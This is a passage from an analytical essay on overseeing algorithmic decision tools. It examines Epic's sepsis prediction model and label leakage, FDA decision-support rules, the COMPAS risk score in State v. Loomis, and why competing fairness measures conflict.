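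Epic Systems makes electronic health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using when Singh's team published its test of the company's sepsis model in 2021. The model calculates a score between 0 and 100 from each patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It adds up weighted inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and medications, and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between five and eight.

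### Why hospitals switched it on

Hospitals already wanted a sepsis alert because federal agencies judge them on sepsis care, clinical guidelines recommend screening, and older alerts were poor. T. Scott Isbell of Saint Louis University Hospital told a laboratory-medicine meeting that his hospital's previous system "fired all the time" (Aquino, 2019). Epic's score appeared in software that staff already had open, and Epic did not charge for it.

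Epic also paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the health-news outlet STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could meet its sepsis requirement with another vendor's model or their own. Glenn Cohen, director of a health-law centre at Harvard, objected that Epic had not published how it calculated the payments, and that adoption rates mean less if the vendor pays for adoption.

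According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the tool did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and no formal system monitored how it performed across hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals were using the tool, but nobody outside Epic had published a validation of it.

### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues (2021) studied 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

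Their main measure was the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team got 0.63. (Tech Brew's *Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse* (2021) reported this as a model that is correct 63% of the time, which is a different quantity. A model that never raised an alert would have been "correct" for about 93% of these stays.)

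At an alert threshold of six, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total). It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and caught 843, so about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to how sepsis and its onset were defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, so the choice of label mattered, as it did with the cost score. Epic had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but it had measured how well the score predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A hospital that read 0.76 to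 0.83 on the information sheet would naturally have taken it as a measure of early warning.

### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Wong and colleagues defined onset more strictly, using formal criteria such as signs of organ failure, and counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria. That still left a problem, because doctors often act on a suspicion of sepsis before the patient meets them.

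A hypothetical patient becomes feverish and confused. At 14:10 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 14:20 the score, which includes antibiotics among its inputs, passes the threshold. At 16:00 laboratory results show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who compares 14:20 with 16:00 records a correct warning, 100 minutes early, but the doctor learned nothing from it because he or she had suspected sepsis ten minutes before the warning.

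Data scientists look for leakage, which is information in the inputs that gives away the answer and would be missing when someone needed a real prediction. They usually check whether any input was recorded after the outcome. The antibiotic order passes this check because it came almost two hours before the official onset. Anyone who works on a ward knows that the order means the doctor already suspects sepsis, but that person is unlikely to know which moment the evaluator counted as the onset, or why it matters.

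Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that staff already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. They then calculated the model's performance three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

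| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model, hospital and patients. A vendor could publish the first figure and a critic the last, and both would have calculated correctly. The last row is the one that matters to a ward that wants early warning. By that measure the alert was close to worthless, because 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study.

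The order times show that the middle row can mislead. In 3,193 of the 3,766 sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. A rule that raised an alert whenever anyone placed such an order would have flagged 85% of cases "early", more than twice the share Epic's model flagged. It would have been useless, because every alert would have followed a decision staff had already made. These early orders may be especially common in American hospitals, because a federal quality measure encourages them to treat suspected sepsis early.

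Leakage does not explain the whole fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. At the first sign of suspicion, the median septic patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of a drop as large as Epic's can therefore occur in a model that uses no orders. The evidence for leakage is the remaining difference and the pattern across orders. Among the orders, the AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the record was cut off before the blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Cutting it off before fluids hardly changed the AUC (0.61). The study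 covers one hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to define sepsis.

A STAT report of September 2021, which Kamran and colleagues cite, had already suggested that the model's choice of variables might explain its poor results. Proving this required knowledge of both medicine and data science. Kamran, Tjandra and Jenna Wiens, who led the work, were computer scientists, and they wrote the paper with physicians and with analysts from the hospital's quality department. Clinical analysts and engineers checked by hand that the software had picked out the right orders. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Wiens says that the data encode clinicians' suspicion "perhaps unintentionally", which suggests that the developer more likely overlooked the problem than hid it.

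Evaluators can make a similar mistake with other medical software. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), a field study of hospital managers by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, found that the managers judged AI tools by their accuracy against labels that did not capture what experts do in practice.

### What Epic disclosed and how it replied

The sepsis case only partly fits Cofone and Strandburg's description of a buyer that lacks the developer's information. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic said that customers' administrators could see its full formula and list of inputs, so a hospital could have checked whether the inputs included medications. Epic held the development data, which came from three organisations that it did not name. But every customer had its own patients' records and could store the scores, and the Michigan researchers used only these two kinds of data.

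Most hospitals lacked someone to run the test and a reason to pay for it. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that accompanied the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) argued that health systems must support their own data scientists. But a hospital that already had the software and could earn money by switching on a sepsis model had little to gain from a slow local study that might lead it to switch the model off.

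Epic disputed the 2021 results. In Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company says that the Michigan team chose a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms, but the team's threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the 67% already missed. The objection also doesn't apply to the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

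Epic's second reply was that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. Some hospitals told STAT that they saw benefits after refining it, though the work took at least a year. Those benefits help justify the model as a product, but the work required weakens the case that hundreds of hospitals could simply switch it on. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late as patients staff might otherwise have missed. Wong and colleagues had used the same number to show how little the score added. Which interpretation is right depends on what else nurses could have done with the time they spent on the other flagged patients.

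The company also told Becker's Hospital Review that deaths from sepsis fell by 22% at Prisma Health, a hospital group, after it started using the model, and by 7% at Yale. If the alert caused those falls, they would matter more than any AUC. But hospitals often change their training, staffing and treatment routines when they introduce an alert, and a fall in deaths cannot be credited to the score until someone separates these effects. Kamran and colleagues cite one study that found septic patients got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model.

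### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of the model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic replaced the model's old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. It also began to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

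Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They repeated the check that had exposed the first version's weakness by recalculating the AUC using only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

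| Health system | AUC before the sepsis criteria | AUC before the first order | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is a large improvement on the old one. It did better at every site, and its AUC drops by no more than 0.03 when the researchers remove the scores that followed an order. These figures are not comparable with the 0.47 from 2024, because the patients and the definition of sepsis differ. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the new test before patients met the sepsis criteria, so part of the apparent progress comes from an easier test.

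The alert burden is still heavy. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. The thresholds also vary so much that a hospital that copied another's setting could miss most of its cases or get far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model locally. All four sites had first trained the model on their own data, so the results don't show how it would perform at a hospital that skips that step.

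Interpreting the test requires both kinds of knowledge. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A data scientist would call the exclusion sensible, but an emergency doctor would want to know what happens to those patients, since the model gives no usable warning for them.

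The other feature is the label. Under the researchers' version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated is therefore recorded as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the test counts a false positive, even though the alert exists to find such cases. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later help to confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In response to the second, they note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch. This is reassuring about the new alerts but less so about alerts in general, since all four sites had used the old version before.

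It is also unclear how fully Epic removed the original source of leakage. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication administration among the new version's inputs, though the small drops in the table suggest that this matters much less than it did. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

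### An exemption that relies on the clinician

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on the theory that a clinician can check its advice. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In outline, it must not analyse medical images or signals; it must display, analyse or print medical information; it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment; and it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. If software fails any of the four, the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical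 Practice* (2026) explains.

The FDA issued the guidance now in force, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January 2026 to replace a version dated 6 January. An FDA graphic on the previous guidance, from 2022, listed risk scores and time-critical outputs as signs that software is a device. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion. The FDA now considers urgency and the degree of automation under the fourth criterion, which concerns whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendations. CITI Program, a training provider that analysed the 6 January text, concludes that time-sensitive software will generally fail the fourth criterion because clinicians lack the time for a review.

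A sepsis alert is urgent by design, so this reading points towards regulating it, although the guidance is non-binding. Urgency is only part of the difficulty, because even a doctor with an hour to spare might need more than clinical knowledge to review the basis of the score.

A doctor might be able to judge a single alert without statistics if the vendor displays the main inputs behind it. If the screen showed that the score had jumped because of an antibiotic order, the doctor who placed the order would see at once that the alert added no new information. The doctor could also recognise a wrong blood-pressure reading or a drug that the patient takes for another reason.

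The doctor cannot judge from one patient how much weight a score deserves in general, so clinicians depend on the vendor's description of its tests. According to another National Law Review article, under the 2026 guidance, labelling should include a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software. Epic could have written an honest account of its first model, citing 405,000 encounters, three health systems and an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. A clinician could understand every word and still have no reason to ask which moment Epic had counted as the onset of sepsis. This problem is easy to overlook because the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, and a vendor can sincerely intend a review that its customers are not equipped to carry out.

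The exemption therefore works best for software whose reasoning a clinician can follow, such as a tool that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline. For a learned proxy, the review has to happen before clinicians start using the alert, and it requires the records of thousands of past patients, including the time of every order. A hospital can do this review once for all its clinicians. It needs a data scientist to run the comparison and someone from the wards to identify which orders show that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

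## Reoffending scores and the case for judging by error rates

A review like that is slow and needs two kinds of expert. On a rival view, an overseer could skip it, because outsiders do not have to understand a decision system if they can see how often it goes wrong and for whom. Counting mistakes takes much less knowledge than explaining them, so if the counts are enough, dual expertise matters far less than the medical cases suggest. Two proposals from legal scholars would put this view into practice.

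Cofone and Strandburg want every developer of a socially important proxy to calculate its error profile, and every decision-maker to publish it. They argue that publication threatens no legitimate secret, because competitors cannot rebuild a formula from its error rates and applicants cannot learn from them how to cheat. An overseer can therefore use the profile as an easy first test. Few errors of either type, in every group, suggest that the developer did its job. If there are many errors of both types, the developer should have to justify the proxy. Between these extremes, the overseer checks whether one type of error far outnumbers the other and whether error rates differ between groups. A proxy that is wrong about 10% of people overall could be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another.

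Making one kind of error more often than another can be defensible. Criminal courts are supposed to let many guilty people go free rather than convict one innocent person, and refusing food stamps to a family that needs them does more harm than giving them to a family that does not. Cofone and Strandburg concede that finding the best balance may take specialised expertise, but they think the public usually has a rough idea of it. A decision-maker that cannot justify its error profile would have to disclose more, in stages. One that has no error profile fails a minimum standard, and they suggest that policymakers might ban the system until the developer supplies one. If nobody can observe the right answers, overseers can still compare how often each group gets the favourable decision, as New York City's bias audits of hiring software do.

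Judging by error rates works best on very bad tools. Cofone and Strandburg cite an investigation of PredPol, software that forecasts where crimes will happen, which found 99.4% to 99.9% false positives, depending on the type of crime. They explain that police departments complain when such software misses a crime but not when it raises a false alarm. A criminologist would want to know how often patrol officers' own guesses are right before calling PredPol worse than the alternative. But these error rates are enough for anyone to question why a police force is paying for the software, even without seeing its code.

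Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose a test called prospective benchmarking that supplies this missing comparison. An agency that adopts a decision tool has its staff handle a random set of cases without it, then compares the results. For example, the Social Security Administration uses software called Insight to flag errors in draft decisions on disability benefits, and it could switch Insight off for a random set of claims. Random selection would avoid a flaw in the agency's evaluation of another tool, which compared branches that volunteered to use the tool with branches that refused. The branches that volunteered may have had more motivated managers.

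Benchmarking suits software that an agency buys from a contractor, because the agency can hold the contractor to a standard of performance without seeing technical details. It also keeps staff in practice at deciding cases themselves. Engstrom and Ho admit several weaknesses. Staff who have worked with a tool may start to look only for the errors it flags, and so agree with it for the wrong reason. They may also try unusually hard on the test cases if they fear for their jobs, or imitate the tool if they like it. Engstrom and Ho suggest giving the test cases to teams that include people who did the work before the tool arrived.

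Scores that predict whether an offender will commit another crime are a hard test for both proposals. The stakes are high, the formula is often secret, and nobody can observe what a person in prison would have done if free.

### What the court knew about COMPAS

COMPAS is a risk assessment that the company Northpointe, now equivant, designed to help corrections officials supervise offenders and plan their treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012, and the scores began to appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

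Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three scales. The judge cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued, among other things, that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its calculation as a trade secret.

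Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that Loomis's copy of the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him before (12), and that he could have corrected any mistake. This protects against clerical error, but a defendant who confirms that he has 12 arrests does not learn how much each one adds to his score, or whether 12 arrests mean the same thing in his town as they did where the developer's data came from.

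Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, had testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court acknowledged that nobody had completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population. Studies elsewhere disagreed. A 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among California inmates. A 2010 study called it reliable, although only the general scale, not the violence scale, met the conventional standard. New York's criminal justice agency found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory.

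Secrecy also left the two sides disagreeing about how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis said that it treats gender as a risk factor. The state said that it assesses everyone in the same way and then ranks men against men and women against women. If Loomis was right, a man and a woman who both score eight should be about equally likely to reoffend. If the state was right, the woman is riskier than most women but probably less risky than the man, because women reoffend less. The court did not establish which account was true, but it held that using gender "promotes accuracy".

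In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked, but "few answers were available". Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought the court should have accepted the brief and taken the company's financial interest into account.

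This looks like the division of knowledge that Cofone and Strandburg describe. The developer knew the weights, the corrections department had bought a tool that nobody had validated on the state's offenders, and the judge saw a bar chart. Secrecy explains only part of the ignorance, though. Wisconsin had records of its offenders and could have compared their scores with what they did later, as the Michigan researchers did with the sepsis alert. The court also turned away the developer, the only party that knew how the score worked, although a company that guards its formula might not have revealed much.

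The court let judges consider the scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. It also required any sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry five written warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked its trade secrets to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
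- The scores rely on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

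These warnings are accurate, but a judge can do little with them. A judge who reads the third warning does not learn how large the disparity might be, or whether to treat a score of eight as a six. A statistician could estimate the disparity for Wisconsin only from the validation study that the state had not completed. The ruling was also easy to present in opposite ways. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the need for warning labels.

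### Why both sides could be right about race

The third warning drew on an analysis that ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, had published two months earlier. It covered the COMPAS scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have been rated low-risk. Cofone and Strandburg add that the overall error rates were similar for the two groups, so the disparity lay in the type of error. They call this pattern disparate asymmetry. (They define a "positive" decision as one that benefits the decision subject, which reverses the usual names. A defendant wrongly rated high-risk is a false negative in their article.)

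Northpointe disputed the analysis, replying that equal scores meant equal risk, whatever the defendant's race. This does not contradict ProPublica's finding, because the two sides divided by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the flagged people reoffended.

A short derivation connects the two. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let *FNR* be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and let *PPV*, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. The score correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *FNR*) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the score flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share that does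 not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

*FPR* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*)

If *PPV* and *FNR* are the same for two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. A hypothetical score with a *PPV* of 0.6 and an *FNR* of 0.4 shows how large the gap can be.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
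| Flagged by the score | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 (60% of those flagged) | 180 (60%) |
| Reoffend but not flagged | 200 (40% of reoffenders) | 120 (40%) |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, as Northpointe would want. Yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint. Suppose the developer lowers group A's false positive rate to 17% without missing any more reoffenders. About 78% of flagged people in group A would then reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, and a judge would have to interpret a flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

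A second example is closer to the Broward County pattern. Suppose 70% of flagged people and 30% of unflagged people reoffend, in both groups. The score is wrong about 30% of people in each group, whatever the base rates. If the base rate is 50% in one group and 40% in the other, the false positive rate is 30% in the first group and 12.5% in the second, and the false negative rate is 30% in the first and 56% in the second. The group with more reoffending has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, and a developer could produce this result without bias or carelessness.

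Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, note that the COMPAS controversy led researchers to formalise such measures of fairness. They found that no model can satisfy all of them except in highly unusual circumstances, such as when the groups have the same base rate. (A model that made no errors would also escape the conflict.)

This weakens two of Cofone and Strandburg's claims. They write that disparate asymmetry "strongly suggests" principal-agent problems in the design of a proxy. But when base rates differ, even a conscientious developer whose flags mean the same thing for everyone can hardly avoid the pattern, so an overseer cannot tell from it alone whether the developer was careless. Cofone and Strandburg do allow a defence, since a suspicious profile only shifts the burden of justification to the decision-maker. But an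 overseer must understand the formula to judge that defence, so judging by error rates still requires some of the data science it was supposed to make unnecessary.

They also claim that if two groups have the same error profile, it is reasonable to conclude that the proxy is unbiased. Whether this is reasonable depends on what counts as an error.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Studies of these scores usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, so both sides' statistics depend on policing as well as on what offenders do. Cofone and Strandburg point out that surveys find similar rates of drug use across ethnic groups, while drug enforcement falls heavily on African Americans.

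Two hypothetical districts each have 1,000 people just out of prison, of whom 300 commit a new crime. Police arrest 200 of the 300 in the first district and 100 in the second, which has fewer patrols. In this simplified example, they arrest nobody who is innocent.

A perfect predictor of crime would flag the 300 people in each district who commit crimes. An evaluator who counted arrests would find a false positive rate of 12.5% in the first district (100 of the 800 people with no new arrest) and 22% in the second (200 of 900). The predictor would look inaccurate, and biased against the district with fewer patrols. A perfect predictor of arrest would flag 200 people in the first district and 100 in the second. It would show no errors, even though it treats the first district as twice as dangerous as the second when the same number of people commit crimes in each.

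An overseer who compared only the error profiles would choose the second score. In principle, Cofone and Strandburg measure errors against the ideal criterion, which would avoid this mistake. But they accept that developers often have only their training or test data, which contains the label rather than the ideal criterion, as the hospital's data contained cost.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as missed court dates and breaches of parole conditions. Missed court dates are the better example, because a parole officer who watches some people more closely will record more of their breaches. An evaluator needs to know how parole works to recognise this difference.

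The COMPAS dispute raises both statistical and criminological questions. A statistician can establish whether the two sides' figures are compatible and how much of the gap in false positives comes from the difference in base rates. Criminology is needed to explain why the base rates differ, including how much of the difference reflects crime and how much reflects policing. A criminologist would also know which offences police tend to miss and whether arrests mean the same thing in Broward County and in rural Wisconsin.

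Neither discipline can decide how many people a state may jail who would not have reoffended, for each crime it prevents. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that judges already differ on this, since stricter judges accept more unnecessary detention than lenient ones in exchange for less crime. The two disciplines also cannot decide whether a flag should imply the same chance of reoffending for each race or whether the false positive rates should be equal. A court might have to decide whether the law permits a different threshold for each race, which would be one way to equalise those rates.

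### A formula that people can read

Another response is to stop using formulas that nobody outside the company can examine. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models simple enough for domain experts to read. The usual objection, that simple models are less accurate, is weak in criminal justice. Abrahamson cites a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model with four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest, and number of prior arrests) predicted later arrests as well as COMPAS did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss Dressel and Farid's 2018 attempt to reconstruct COMPAS, which suggested that COMPAS itself is close to a weighted sum.

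Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk assessments in use around the world rely on traditional statistics rather than machine learning. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations give mixed results on whether such methods predict crime better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because the inputs are few and simple, whereas machine learning gains most from complicated data such as images, sound and text. COMPAS was therefore opaque mainly because Northpointe kept it secret.

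With a readable formula, Loomis could have seen how much his 12 arrests added to his score, his expert could have questioned the weights, and the court would not have had to guess how the tool used gender. A criminologist who read the four-variable model would notice that two of its variables, the number of prior arrests and the age at first arrest, partly reflect police activity. A data scientist could add that age is related to race in American criminal data, because Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. A conversation of this kind exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model.

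But the four-variable model also predicted arrests, so it has the same label problem as COMPAS. The conflict between the two measures of fairness applies to it too, because the formula for the false positive rate holds for any score, however simple, and readers would still have to choose a threshold.

They could also approve a readable score that works badly. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, adds up nine factors with whole-number weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that the PSA's recommendations led to more misclassification and more false positives for reoffending than the decisions of judges who did not have it. This suggests that the PSA recommended cash bail more often than necessary. Anyone could have read the nine factors and found them sensible, because detecting the weakness required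 a comparison of outcomes and a good deal of statistics.

### What judges do with the scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have some predictive power, but not much. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so if one reoffender is paired with one non-reoffender, the non-reoffender gets the higher risk score roughly three times in ten. For sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75. Very few studies report calibration, which a judge would need in order to know how much risk a score represents.

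The evidence on race mostly concerns Northpointe's question, not ProPublica's. The review of 11 studies of pretrial tools found that accuracy was generally comparable across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found it lower for defendants of colour. But the researchers mostly tested whether people with the same prediction reoffended at the same rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparing false positive and false negative rates might have given a different result.

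Comparing scores with judges is harder than Engstrom and Ho's benchmarking suggests. A second official can decide the same disability claim again, but a second judge's opinion in a bail case does not show what the defendant would have done if released. If the court detains the defendant, nobody finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects any error profile for a reoffending score, because the false positives who matter most, those in jail who would not have reoffended, never appear in the data.

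Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly overcame the problem of not knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The courts they studied assigned bail cases at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. The lenient judges released defendants whom the strict ones would have jailed, so the researchers could see how those defendants behaved. They tried a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In the simulations, following an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. These estimates assume that judges follow the algorithm, which in practice they often do not.

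Other researchers have run an experiment very close to prospective benchmarking, the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. It covered 1,891 cases, and judges saw the PSA's recommendation in some but not in others. When they saw it, they followed it 70% of the time. False positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between the two sets of cases, and this held across gender and race. One trial of the PSA cannot settle the matter for COMPAS, but its results are consistent with the wider literature. A review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

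When judges depart from a score, the results vary. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that departures tended to lengthen the sentences of Black offenders, and that the tool's influence on judges declined over time. Angelova and colleagues (2025), who studied 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

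An overseer who has only the score's error profile would miss all of this. The profile describes recommendations, but the public has an interest in the decisions that follow. Judges can limit the harm from false positives by recognising and ignoring them, but they can also ignore a good score, which then achieves little. Loomis's sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. This fits the evidence that scores rarely change decisions much, although his account is less reliable because he was defending his own sentence.

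### How far the figures can take an overseer

Wisconsin shows the value of requiring error rates. Under Cofone and Strandburg's rule, the corrections department would have needed an error profile for COMPAS before using it in decisions about people's liberty. The court would then have had performance figures to discuss instead of a warning that none existed. The profile would also have shown whether COMPAS was much less accurate for one group than for another, and such a difference deserves an explanation whatever the base rates are. The requirement would not have exposed Northpointe's formula.

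Cofone and Strandburg let the developer decide how to calculate the error profile, provided it follows best practice and discloses its methods. The choice of label, follow-up period and threshold can all change the result. Engstrom and Ho describe how Sunnyvale, a Californian city famous in the 1990s for measuring its own performance, changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell. An overseer would need enough data science to notice a similar adjustment to an error profile, and enough knowledge of criminal justice to see why a developer might prefer to count arrests over one year instead of convictions over three.

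An overseer who finds a disparity like the one in Broward County should therefore ask for each group's base rate, positive predictive value and false negative rate. A statistician can then use the formula to work out how much each contributes to the gap. If flags are less reliable for one group, the developer needs to repair the model or explain a shortage of data. If the gap comes mainly from base rates, a criminologist can check whether the difference between the groups is smaller for outcomes that depend less on policing than arrests do, such as missed court dates.

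An error profile that shows no problems also needs some checking, because error rates won't reveal a bad label if the score predicts that label accurately. Even after all these checks, a legislature or court would have to decide which errors to accept and who should bear them. In *Loomis*, the court restricted how judges could use the score but set no limit on how often it could be wrong.

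## Facial recognition and DNA software in court

The judges in *Loomis* ruled on a secret formula without learning how it worked, but judges in two later cases did not accept a manufacturer's secrecy as a reason to leave software unexamined. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that a police force had breached equality law by using facial recognition software it had never checked for bias. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), appeal judges in the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered prosecutors to give a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA program.

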